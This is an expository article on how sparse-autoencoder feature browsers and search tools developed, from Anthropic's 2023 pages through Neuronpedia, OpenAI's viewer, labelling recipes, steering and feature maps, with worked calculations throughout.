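The correlation of 0.74 reflects misses as well as false alarms. If the feature were simply on or off, that figure and the 81% would together imply that it was active on about two-thirds of Arabic tokens, since $0.74^2/0.81\approx0.68$. This is only a rough illustration, because the real activation varies in strength. But a feature's page can leave out a lot, since it shows only examples where the feature was active and none of the Arabic text where it was inactive.

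In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) identify this as a general limit of activating examples. To measure it, they use a language model to write new texts that resemble a feature's examples, then check how reliably the feature activates on them.

Anthropic's second view helps with the problem by starting from a text. For each of 25 prepared texts, it displays every feature active on each token. A similar display of an Arabic passage shows that other features activate on some of the tokens A/1/3450 misses. A/1/3450 doesn't activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", but A/1/3134 does. When the tokenizer splits a character in two, A/1/3450 usually activates only on the second half and A/1/3399 on the first.

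*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had made the same switch for images in 2018, when it listed the neurons active at one spot in a photograph. Features suit this kind of display better than neurons because fewer of them are active at once. In random text, the average A/1 feature was inactive on 88% of tokens, compared with 54% for the average neuron. Many features were active on fewer than one token in 1,000. The view was limited to a fixed selection of 25 texts, so readers couldn't use it to find features that respond to Tamil if none of those texts contained any.

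### What came from Microscope and the Distill articles

Shan Carter and Chris Olah worked on both Microscope and this browser. At Anthropic, Carter managed the team and helped Brian Chen, who built the interface to replace a much earlier version by Trenton Bricken. Olah made the histograms coloured by the proxy tests. According to the acknowledgements, people behind most of the other tools of the period commented on the paper, including Nick Cammarata of *Curve Detectors*, Steven Bills and William Saunders from OpenAI's neuron viewer, Neel Nanda, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith.

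Some of the methods also have documented sources. Bricken and colleagues cite *Curve Detectors* for the plot that weights activations by their size, and they relate their standard for a good feature to that paper's tests of causality, generality and purity. The scored labels follow the method of Bills and colleagues. The practice of printing outside researchers' comments under the paper comes from the Circuits thread.

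Other similarities may be coincidence. Both Microscope and the Anthropic browser give every unit a page, including those no paper discusses, but Bricken and colleagues don't trace the layout to Microscope. Smith's bins and Anthropic's activation intervals are nearly the same idea, published three months apart. Anthropic's researchers cite Smith's results, but they present the intervals as a correction to their own earlier habits. *Curve Detectors* had already sampled images from every range of activation in 2020. Smith could have got the idea from there too, or from the obvious worry he described in his post.

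The two groups soon partly merged. Cunningham co-wrote Anthropic's next large study of features, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which appeared less than eight months after the first browser.

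## What changed on the page as dictionaries grew to millions of features?

Anthropic's 2023 browser covered only two small models, both Anthropic's own. Callum McDougall, who also co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, wrote an open-source library called sae_vis that generates the same kind of page for other models. Researchers elsewhere adopted it, and the layout became common. Meanwhile, dictionaries grew from thousands of features to millions, and models from one layer to many. As a result, some of the original panels took a lot of computation to produce or became hard to interpret.

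### From Anthropic's layout to a common format

*SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) offers two views. The feature-centric view copies Anthropic's page for a single feature. The prompt-centric view starts from a text, as Anthropic's second view did, but users can supply any prompt instead of choosing from 25 prepared ones. They pick a token and a metric, and the library lists the features that score highest on that metric.

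A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a comment on McDougall's *sae vis announcement post* that the library had saved the team from writing its own. Another commenter reported that Neuronpedia was using the library extensively to generate pages. At the time, Lin was rebuilding the site around sparse autoencoders.

McDougall later stopped actively maintaining the library, and Decode Research, which supports Neuronpedia, continued the work in a separate copy of the code. Its *SAEDashboard* (2024) keeps the activations, logits and correlations from Anthropic's layout and mainly adds the ability to produce pages in bulk. In an early version, the developers were still looking for a way to split the work across several jobs. The documentation's example for Neuronpedia processes 64 features at a time, so a dictionary of 131,072 features takes 2,048 batches.

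Neuronpedia describes its pages as showing top activations, top logits, activation density and live testing. All of these except live testing come from the 2023 layout, as does the automatic label. The list doesn't include Anthropic's red and blue underlines, which show the effects of ablation.

The computation needed to draw the underlines is a likely reason. The program has to run the model again for every feature on every passage, so with 20 passages per page, a dictionary of 131,072 features would need about 2.6 million extra runs. Each run also takes more computation in a deep model than in a one-layer model, because it has to pass through all the layers after the feature.

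Neuronpedia also has a panel of similar features, which takes less computation than a correlation panel. Correlating two features requires recording both of their activations over a large body of text. Neuronpedia's panel uses the cosine similarity of the features' directions, which for directions of length one is $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$ and can be computed without any text. The two measures can give different results, because features with different directions may still be active on the same tokens.

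### Anthropic's pages for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published their browser in May 2024. It covers features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three come from the same model, so an address needs only the dictionary and the feature number. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is 34M/31164353.

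The 2023 practice of giving every feature a page would have made little sense for the largest dictionary, which had 34 million features. About 65% of them never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, so their pages would have had few or no examples. That leaves about 12 million live features, compared with about 2.7 million in the 4M dictionary and 1 million in the 1M dictionary. These figures are upper limits on the number of useful pages, not counts of the pages online. Anthropic also chose not to link to the examples for one feature, which activates on text about drugs, slurs and violence, because they "contain rather unpleasant content".

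The pages kept the strongest examples and the samples from evenly spaced activation intervals. Anthropic also showed images, because many features respond to pictures of a subject even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. The researchers chose these images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Such images can show that a feature responds to pictures of a particular bridge, but not how often it responds to pictures of other things.

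Because Claude is proprietary, the text examples come from public collections instead of Anthropic's training data. These collections contain none of the "Human:" and "Assistant:" conversations that Anthropic used to turn the model into a chatbot, so several features that activate on a wide range of such conversations have pages full of interviews, film dialogue and forum posts. When the researchers forced one of these features to a strongly negative value, Claude dropped its assistant persona and answered more like a person. The examples alone would have given a reader little reason to expect this.

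Anthropic also used a simplified tokenizer in the publication, so readers can't rely on seeing the model's real token boundaries, which can matter a lot when interpreting a feature. For example, the 2023 explanation of the base64 digit feature depended on how the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits.

Templeton and colleagues relied more on experiments in the paper than on panels for evidence of features' effects. Logit weights are less reliable for a feature halfway through a deep model like Claude. The researchers could measure a feature's effect by ablating it, but they called this much slower than a gradient-based approximation because it takes one run for every active feature at every position. On two prompts, the approximation had a correlation of about 0.81 with the ablation effects, compared with only 0.12 for activation strength. So the features that are most active on a text aren't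 necessarily the ones that most affect the model's prediction.

Templeton and colleagues also needed a new way to test what activates a feature, because a program can recognise Arabic script but can't detect whether a passage is about neuroscience. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 (text unrelated to the proposed description) to 3 (text that the description identifies cleanly). As with the Arabic feature, the strongest activations matched the description best. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't apply to a typical page.

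### OpenAI's viewer for GPT-2 and GPT-4

Sixteen days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI published a viewer for several dictionaries from GPT-2 Small and one of 16 million features from GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that only 7% of the GPT-4 features were dead, which leaves about 15 million that could have examples. Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that the viewer's home page highlights some of the interesting features.

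The examples differ from Anthropic's partly because of how OpenAI trained its autoencoders. Instead of penalizing the total activation, OpenAI used an encoder called TopK that keeps only the $k$ strongest features at each token:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big)$$

If the encoder's sums for four features are 4, 3, 0.2 and 0.1, a ReLU keeps all four, but TopK with $k=2$ keeps only the first two. TopK therefore removes many of the weak activations that made random examples confusing on earlier pages. However, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (preprint, 2024) reports that a large fraction of the random activations, especially in GPT-4, still didn't have a single clear meaning.

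OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes one GPT‑4 feature as "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". The feature's five examples include a passage about the "warts" of software systems and another about the corruption of churches, but one praises the perfection of a mental image, without "the slightest blurring". "Perfection, or the lack of it" might describe the feature better. OpenAI listed having no good way to check such interpretations as one of the work's limitations.

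Unlike Neuronpedia, OpenAI did include ablation effects. For example, a GPT-2 feature that activates inside nested quotation marks promotes tokens that close one or both sets of quotes. Gao and colleagues found such effects often interpretable, and devised a measure of how concentrated they are. They ablated a feature at one token and recorded the change in every logit at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. If these changes form a list $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the effective number of logits affected is

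$$\left(\frac{\sum_j|\delta_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}}\right)^2$$

For the changes 3, 4, 0 and 0, this gives 49/25, or about two of the four logits. In GPT-2 Small, a typical feature affected 10 to 14% of the logits by this measure, compared with 60% for a single entry of the residual stream. That is relatively concentrated, but GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a panel that lists ten leaves out nearly all of the 5,000 to 7,000 tokens a typical feature affects at each position.

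| Browser | Examples | Evidence about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Short passages from the whole activation range | Logit weights and ablation underlines on the page |
| Anthropic, 2024 | The same approach, plus hand-picked images | Mainly steering experiments in the paper |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Passages where the feature is active | Ablation effects in the viewer |
| Neuronpedia | Top activations, plus text the reader enters | Top logits on the page, plus live steering |

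### One page, and about 190 active tokens

Neuronpedia has a fairly ordinary page for feature 16236 in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The feature is labeled "references to web browsers and related online activities" and comes from a dictionary of about 131,000 features in Llama Scope, a collection by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

The ten tokens with the highest logit weights are " browsers" at 0.08, " Mayer" at 0.07, and then "layers", "Directions", " Internet", " browser", ".userAgent", " Daw", " navigator" and "-UA", all at 0.06. Six of them relate to browsers. JavaScript on a web page can use `navigator.userAgent` to find out which browser a visitor has, and "UA" is a common abbreviation of "user agent". The list is consistent with the label, but it also suggests a narrower subject, such as code or text that identifies a browser.

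The weights are weak evidence. " Mayer" and " Daw" are mixed in with the browser tokens. The tokens with negative weights include a fragment of Thai text (−0.09), "udev" (−0.07) and "XmlElement" (−0.06), and none of these suggests an opposite of browsers. The Thai fragment's weight is also larger in magnitude than any of the positive weights. The model has 32 layers, so more than a dozen still process this feature's output before the final logits.

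Neuronpedia's sample for this page has 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, and the feature's activation density is 0.006%. The expected number of active tokens is therefore

$$24{,}576\times128\times0.00006\approx189$$

Since the density is rounded, the true number could be from about 173 to 204. Some of these tokens may be in the same passage, which would leave fewer than 190 passages to choose from.

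This affects what a list of top examples shows. In the toy distribution from the previous section, nine-tenths of a feature's active tokens fell in the lowest tenth of its range. Here that would mean about 170 weak activations and only 19 stronger ones. A top-20 list would include all 19 and one weak example, so it would happen to cover most of the range. Taking two examples from each interval would also use nearly all the stronger activations. A sample of 100 million tokens, as on Anthropic's 2023 pages, would contain about 600 stronger activations, and the top 20 would all come from the extreme end.

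A small sample can also miss a second meaning. If 1% of the feature's activations were about something other than browsers, a sample of 189 independent activations would have about a 15% chance ($0.99^{189}$) of including none of them.

Rarer features have too few examples for even a short list:

| Activation density | Active tokens in 3.1 million | Chance of none | Active tokens in 100 million |
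|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% | 189 | Practically zero | 6,000 |
| One in a million | 3 | 4% | 100 |
| One in 10 million | 0.3 | 73% | 10 |

(The chances assume that activations are independent of one another.)

As dictionaries grow, each feature tends to be active on a smaller share of tokens. This share, the feature's density, averages the number of features active per token divided by the number of live features. In Anthropic's 34M dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token and about 12 million were alive, so the average density was below one in 40,000. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. To find 20 examples for such a feature, a browser's developers would have to run the model on about 20 billion tokens.

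### What a reader can do with a live model

On many Neuronpedia pages, readers can enter their own text and see where the feature activates. This restores an option that the Deep Visualization Toolbox offered for images in 2015. Readers can also choose text that should activate the feature and check whether it does, which a fixed page doesn't allow.

Templeton and colleagues used their internal tools to test what feature 1M/1013764 represents. It activated on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar mistakes in two other programming languages, and it activated on those as well. It didn't activate on typos in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also activated on division by zero and invalid inputs, which involve no typo. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code,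 though probably not all of them.

Readers can also steer a model, which means changing the strength of a feature and seeing what the model writes. In Anthropic's version, the researchers choose a value $c$ for the feature and hold it there at every token, while keeping everything else in the residual stream, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. This amounts to

$$\mathbf{x}\ \leftarrow\ \mathbf{x}+\big(c-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

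Setting $c=0$ gives ordinary ablation. If a feature's highest observed activation is 5, steering at ten times that maximum means setting $c=50$. This adds 50 times the feature's direction at a token where the feature is inactive, and 46 times that direction where its activation is already 4.

With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum activation, Claude identified itself as the bridge. Setting the code-error feature to a high value made Claude invent an error message for a correct program, while a strongly negative value made it predict a faulty program's output as if the program were correct. Researchers could not have established these effects from the dataset examples.

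Interesting results usually required setting a feature to values outside the range observed. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while related features normally activate together. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as a single token repeated forever. A successful steering experiment is therefore good evidence that the direction can influence the model, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

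A learned feature also isn't necessarily the best tool for steering. Templeton and colleagues picked seven cases where their features worked and compared those features with directions computed from a few examples. The simpler directions worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. Picking only cases where the features worked biased the comparison in their favour, and the researchers cautioned that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples. Neuronpedia also hosts the data for *AxBench*, a Stanford project whose subtitle gives the opposite result, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

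Neuronpedia's steering tool works with chat and reasoning models, and users can set the strength, temperature and random seed. It also accepts directions that don't come from an autoencoder. Live computation requires a model that the site can run, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-4. Neuronpedia offers only some live computation even for certain open models. For example, visitors to *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, its release page for OpenAI's December 2023 dictionaries, must contact the team to search by running text through the model.

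In March 2024, the site opened what it describes as the first API for interpretability, which lets other programs use the site. A researcher can, for example, fetch the logit weights of a thousand features without opening a thousand pages. Authors can also embed a page in an article or blog post, so that readers can explore the evidence rather than see only screenshots, as in Smith's 2023 post about the dollar-sign feature.

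### How labels came to use logits as well as examples

gpt-4o-mini generated the browser feature's label using the recipe OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. That recipe doesn't include the logit weights, so ".userAgent" can't have influenced the label.

OpenAI's scoring can favour labels that are too broad, as in the earlier "cat" example. Gao and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. They cite a real neuron that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation covering every use of "stop" still gets a high score.

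Anthropic's labelling recipe had included promoted and suppressed tokens from the start, and Anthropic later labelled the features in its attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another on one prompt. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is an attempt to replicate the recipe for those graph labels. The labelling model receives 24 tokens around each strong activation, the token with the highest activation, and the ten tokens the feature promotes most. When the passages have no obvious theme, the model can name the feature by what the feature predicts. For one GPT-2 feature, OpenAI's o3 accidentally included some of its reasoning in the label: "TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions". The passage shown with the label, about a man walking out of a branch of something, might never have suggested photography.

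The choice of labelling model can matter as much as the recipe. For one feature of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, the same recipe produced the label "con" with gemini-2.0-flash and "science/tech" with gpt-4.1-nano. The passage shown for both labels contains "study population was non-consecutively included", so one model apparently described the letters and the other the subject. For a feature in Llama-3.1-8B, two models both wrote "consciousness", which is more encouraging, although both were given the same kind of evidence.

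A simpler recipe, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, leaves out the logits and forces the labelling model to be concise. Short labels are easy to scan in a list, but with this recipe gemini-2.5-flash labelled three features "cute" in layers 19, 23 and 27 of the same Llama model. These features might represent the same thing at different stages, or one might respond to the word while another helps predict what follows it.

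Both of Neuronpedia's recipes also rely on strong activations, whereas Anthropic's 2023 recipe had included weaker ones too.

### Feature pages in late 2026

In October 2026, Neuronpedia's front page offered more than five terabytes of data and a search over 50 million features and other directions. Researchers were still adding dictionaries for new models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The same kind of page could now display directions from other methods, such as probes, which researchers train to detect a chosen property. But newer displays, including two from Anthropic, had the most prominent places on the front page.

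A natural language autoencoder uses text where a sparse autoencoder uses a list of active features. Neuronpedia presents it as a way to translate a model's internal activity into text, so readers get a description instead of looking up each feature's label.

The Jacobian lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. Neuronpedia presents the lens as revealing a "global workspace" in language models, a term from theories of the mind for information that many processes can use at once.

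## How does a reader find a feature worth looking at?

Giving every feature its own page only helps readers who know which page to open. This was hardly a problem for image networks. Before its last stages, InceptionV1 has at most a few hundred channels per layer, so a reader can look at a picture of each one. At one second per picture, 512 channels take less than nine minutes. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live features, which would take about 139 days of continuous viewing at the same speed.

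One second is also optimistic for a language model, because the reader has to read a label or some passages instead of glancing at a picture. The features' numbers don't help either, since their order is arbitrary and feature 31164353 has no particular connection to feature 31164354. Templeton and colleagues found their dictionaries too large to inspect exhaustively, so they had to develop ways of searching them.

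### The activation atlas

Google Research and OpenAI published an activation atlas, a map of InceptionV1, in March 2019, a year before Microscope. It shows combinations of neurons activating together, while a grid would show one neuron at a time. They reasoned that the network rarely uses a neuron alone. Their article compares neurons to letters, because seeing how letters combine into words gives more insight into English than seeing the letters alone.

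Making an atlas of one layer takes four steps:

1. Run a million random ImageNet photographs through the network. For each photograph, record the activations of all the layer's neurons at one random position, avoiding the edges. This gives a million lists of numbers, with perhaps 512 numbers in each.
2. Give each list a position in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar lists close together.
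3. Draw a grid over the result and average all the lists that fall in the same cell.
4. Synthesize an image for each cell's average.

The last step needs a different objective from the one for a single channel. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the cell's average and $\mathbf{h}$ the activations that the synthesized image produces. The obvious quantity to maximize is $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, but an image can score well on it by activating many neurons strongly, including the wrong ones. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the angle between the two:

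$$\frac{(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})^{n+1}}{(\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert)^{n}}$$

For example, let $\mathbf{v}$ be (1, 0), so that only the first of two neurons should be active. On the plain product, an image with activations (3, 4) scores 3 and one with (2, 0) scores 2, so the first image ranks higher although it mostly activates the wrong neuron. With $n=1$, the scores are 1.8 and 2, and the second image ranks higher.

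The size of a cell can show how many activations it contains, and its caption names the class that those activations most support. The researchers estimated the support for class $c$ by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the class's logit, $\mathbf{h}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\,\text{logit}_c$, and averaging over the cell.

In the atlas of layer 4c, animal heads are at the top left, with fur, then legs, then bare ground below them. The ground turns gradually into beaches and open water. A reader can fade out everything that doesn't support a chosen class. For "fireboat" in layer 4d, this leaves windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" more strongly than they support "fireboat".

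A map like this could look meaningful and still be a poor guide to the network, so it matters that the researchers tested some of what they saw in it. An atlas comparing frying pans with woks showed something like noodles on the wok side. According to OpenAI, adding noodles to the corner of a frying-pan photograph fooled the network 45% of the time. Google Research's article reports testing ten such patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches produced the intended wrong class in about 40% of images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. The researchers had picked promising pairs of classes and said that not every comparison yields a patch, but they hadn't known about these weaknesses before looking at the atlas.

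Averaging can hide differences between the activations in a cell. If half are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the synthesized image shows a mixture that may not have occurred in any photograph. The grid size therefore affects what a reader sees. The atlas also isn't strictly a feature browser, because its cells aren't units, so a reader who finds an interesting cell has no neuron to look up.

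### Maps of feature directions

Anthropic's 2023 browser came with a map that leads to individual features. Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to place the features of the small dictionary A/0 and the larger A/1 on one plane. Each point is a feature, and its position depends on the feature's direction, so no text is needed to draw the map. A reader can find a broad feature from A/0 near the narrower ones that replace it in A/1. The base64 features form one cluster and the Arabic-script features another. These clusters resemble the neuron families that the circuits team had sorted by hand.

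Two features can be close together on this map without being active on the same text. The base64 features for letters and for digits, for example, are seldom active on the same token, but they promote nearly the same next tokens. Bricken and colleagues suspect that features have similar directions mainly because they have similar effects on the output.

"Towards Monosemanticity" suggests a workflow that might suit larger models, in which a reader first uses a small dictionary to see what kinds of features exist, then opens a larger one to study the details. The larger dictionaries need such a guide. One of them, A/4, has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

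In 2024 Templeton and colleagues made local maps, each showing one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet and the features with the most similar directions. These maps have fewer points to fit onto the page, but a reader must first find the central feature some other way.

### What a flat map gets wrong

A layer with 512 neurons has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another, and unit vectors along any two of them are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. On a flat page, no more than three points can all be the same distance from one another. A map of 512 equally unrelated features must therefore put some of them closer together than others, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the closer ones are more related.

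UMAP deals with this by giving priority to each point's nearest neighbours, so the distance between two far-apart clusters means little. Even the neighbours can be wrong. The atlas researchers warned that the layout can be very sensitive to the algorithm's settings, and that t-SNE, another common algorithm, could give a different map. Similar things appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two different layers. The researchers also traced paths across the atlas, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but didn't know whether these paths were smooth in the original space.

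In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two Gemma 2 features related to music albums. The features were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted how close they were. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, therefore shows a graph next to the UMAP map. To build the graph, the tool covers all the features with balls of a fixed radius, measured in the original space. Each ball becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their balls share a feature.

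Two balls of radius 1, centred on 1 and 3, are enough to cover five points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first contains 0, 1 and 2, and the second contains 2, 3 and 4. They share the point 2, so the graph has two nodes joined by an edge. For real features, the tool shrinks the balls by a tenth at a time until none holds more than five features, a limit that users can change. The layout still partly determines where the nodes appear on the screen, but it doesn't affect the edges.

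The tool also leaves most features out. Users load a list of concepts, and the tool retrieves the features whose automatic labels resemble them. Yan and colleagues argue that mapping every feature may not be meaningful when many are of poor quality. They tried lists of 1,448 everyday concepts and 1,683 academic subjects on dictionaries of about 65,000 features, one for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. In one layer, a single node held features for sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals. The developers found such examples with their own tool and report no user study, so it's unclear whether the graph would help other people avoid the mistakes that are easy to make with a UMAP map.

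### Sorting, and the use of random order

In Anthropic's 2023 browser, readers can sort a dictionary's features by measures such as maximum activation and density. This helps them find features with extreme values, but they learn little about the dictionary as a whole from the first page of results.

The browser also has a random order, which Bricken and colleagues recommend to readers who want to check the claim that a typical feature makes sense. Their own evidence came from one author, who scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without being told which were which. The median score was 12 for the features' intervals and 0 for the neurons', where 0 meant that he couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Because the scores came from one person who worked on the project, it helps that anyone can repeat the exercise.

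A reader can check whether nearly all the features make sense by opening a small random sample of pages. If a tenth of the features made no sense, a reader who opened 30 random pages would have only about a 4% chance of understanding all of them ($0.9^{30}\approx0.04$). For this check to work, the reader has to count every page opened. Neuronpedia has a button that opens a random feature, but a reader who keeps pressing it until a good one comes up is choosing examples, and the sample is no longer random.

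In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool that sorts features by their connection with a text classifier's mistakes. In the main example, the model classifies news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, and the dictionary has 6,144 features. For each feature, the tool takes the articles that activate it and counts each combination of predicted and correct category. A user who wants to know why the model mistakes technology news for business news can then list first the features with the highest share of that error.

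Ranking features by error rate can favour those with very little data. A feature active in two articles, both misclassified, has an error rate of 100% and would rank above one with 300 errors in 1,000 articles. Readers therefore need the column in SAEfarer's table that shows how often each feature is active.

Five PhD students familiar with sparse autoencoders tried the tool in two-hour video calls, with 30 minutes to explore the news model freely. They generally found the rankings helpful and clear. Several asked for the whole article, because a snippet often didn't show whether the model or the dataset's own category was wrong. Most wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which Anthropic's 2023 browser already showed for its prepared texts. Three wanted to search for features by token. One called it a nice tool but thought the quality of the dictionaries would limit it. This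 was a small pilot without a comparison, so the requests are more informative than the praise.

### Searching by label and by running a text

One of Neuronpedia's two kinds of search compares the reader's query with the features' automatic labels. A separate model converts the query and every label into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The site then shows the features whose label embeddings are closest to the query's. A search for "automobile" can therefore find a feature labelled "cars".

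For the second kind, which the site calls search via inference, the reader enters a passage. The site runs it through the model and lists the features that match it best. The ranking doesn't use the labels. Neuronpedia's *Temporal Feature Analysis*, a release page for one set of features, offers ready-made passages on subjects such as food, law and programming.

Templeton and colleagues mainly used prompts to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they gave the model "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature on "Bridge" was the one for that bridge. The second most active responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, the third to phrases involving "Golden Gate", the fourth to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the fifth to landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Searching labels for the bridge's name would probably have missed the landmarks feature. Labels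 still helped the researchers read the list quickly, and they compared labels to variable names, a comparison the circuits articles had made for synthesized images.

Label search depends on accurate labels. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns that the labels GPT-3.5 wrote for GPT-2's features are often inaccurate, and recommends checking the top tokens on Neuronpedia. A mislabelled feature is hard to find even if its page has many good examples. Labels can also match the wrong sense of a query. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox" in layer after layer of Gemma 2, they consistently got features about Fox News.

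A label search can find concepts that nobody would know how to put into a passage. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a label search in SigLIP, a vision model, that found features that seem to represent depth and perspective. Earlier work had reported that such features were unique to another vision model, DINOv2. The paper calls its finding anecdotal. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that instead compares a query with embeddings of the neurons themselves and returns the ten closest matches.

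### One query, different features

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of search in one interface. It uses Neuronpedia's data and labels for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features in each of 26 layers. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a user searched the labels for "superhero" and chose a feature from layer 11. The user then ran superhero names through the model to see which other features were active on tokens such as "Superman" and "Batman".

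| Feature | How the user found it | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 6610 | Its label, "references to superhero characters and their narratives" | Names of superheroes |
| 9638 | Active on the same names | Characters from entertainment franchises, including Harry Potter, but not Hercules or Sun Wukong |
| 12945 | Active on the same names | Passages on many unrelated subjects |

Running the names turned up a feature that helped the user define the first one more precisely, and another that was no use. Some irrelevant features are to be expected, because any token also activates features unrelated to the reader's topic. The user concluded that 6610 stands for heroes in general and 9638 for characters from entertainment franchises. The evidence for 9638 is reasonable, since it did not activate when the user tested it on heroes from mythology. Li and colleagues don't describe the same test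 for 6610.

ConceptViz also helps users choose a layer. It finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the query across all layers, ranks the layers within each set by how many of the labels come from them, and averages each layer's three ranks. After choosing a layer, the user sees a map of its features, with a red pin for the query.

Twelve computer science students tested the interface. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders, and three had worked on explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. They then rated ten statements from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for wanting to use the system again.

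These ratings show that the students liked the interface. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with another tool, so the study doesn't show whether it helps people find better features than Neuronpedia does, or find them faster. They report ratings and comments, but not how many students found a suitable feature for negative emotions. They acknowledge that novices might have more trouble and that guided tasks may not resemble real research.

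### Maps made from labels

The map in ConceptViz looks much like Anthropic's, but it positions each feature by the embedding of its label. Two features labelled "cute" would be next to each other even if their directions were at right angles, and a wrong label puts a feature in the wrong neighbourhood. In the other worked example, Li and colleagues describe a user who found feature 983, "references to plants and plant-related topics", in a cluster about the environment. One of the passages that activated it strongly was about a factory, so the feature seems to respond to the word "plant" as well as to vegetation. A user couldn't have told this from its place on the map. One of the students complained that the map didn't always separate the features relevant to a query from the rest.

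Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, address the clutter of such maps with Concept Explorer, a tool that shows features at several levels. They applied it to 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, with labels written by GPT-5 mini. The tool links features with similar labels and takes random walks along the links. The features visited most often become landmarks, and the top level shows only these. Selecting a landmark opens a new map of the features it stands for. One landmark about symbols and markers opened into 20 features, including groups for programming tokens and list separators.

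Marcílio-Jr and Eler say that the tool helps users find rare concepts, which appear as isolated points or as landmarks with few features. A feature found this way has an unusual label, but it may still be active on many tokens. Marcílio-Jr and Eler give a worked example but no user study.

Labels on a map of this kind can reflect the labelling prompt as well as the features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's prompt for GPT-5 mini marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and several of the labels mention the brackets. One describes its feature as responding to short interface tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". GPT-5 mini was apparently describing the formatting of its prompt. They also report a group of features for placeholder markers, with double angle brackets as an example, and part of that group may exist only because of how they asked for the labels.

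## How did connections between features return to the display?

Clicking a neuron in the Distill articles brought up its weights to 50 neighbours on either side. The feature pages of 2023 and 2024 had no comparable view. They showed which text activates a feature and which tokens it promotes, but very little about what the feature is built from.

Connections were missing partly because Anthropic's 2023 dictionaries came from a one-layer model and its 2024 dictionaries from a single point in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, so neither had features in earlier layers to connect to. Dictionaries for every layer would not have been enough, because multiplying out the weights between features produces many large but meaningless numbers, and the strength of a connection in a transformer also depends on the input text.

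### Interference weights

Two neurons in adjacent layers of InceptionV1 have weights between them that anyone can look up. For two features, a researcher has to calculate the equivalent. Feature $s$ adds its output direction $\mathbf{d}_s$ to the residual stream, and a later feature $t$ reads the stream along its input direction $\mathbf{e}_t$, so the connection between them is

$$V_{st}=\mathbf{d}_s\cdot\mathbf{e}_t$$

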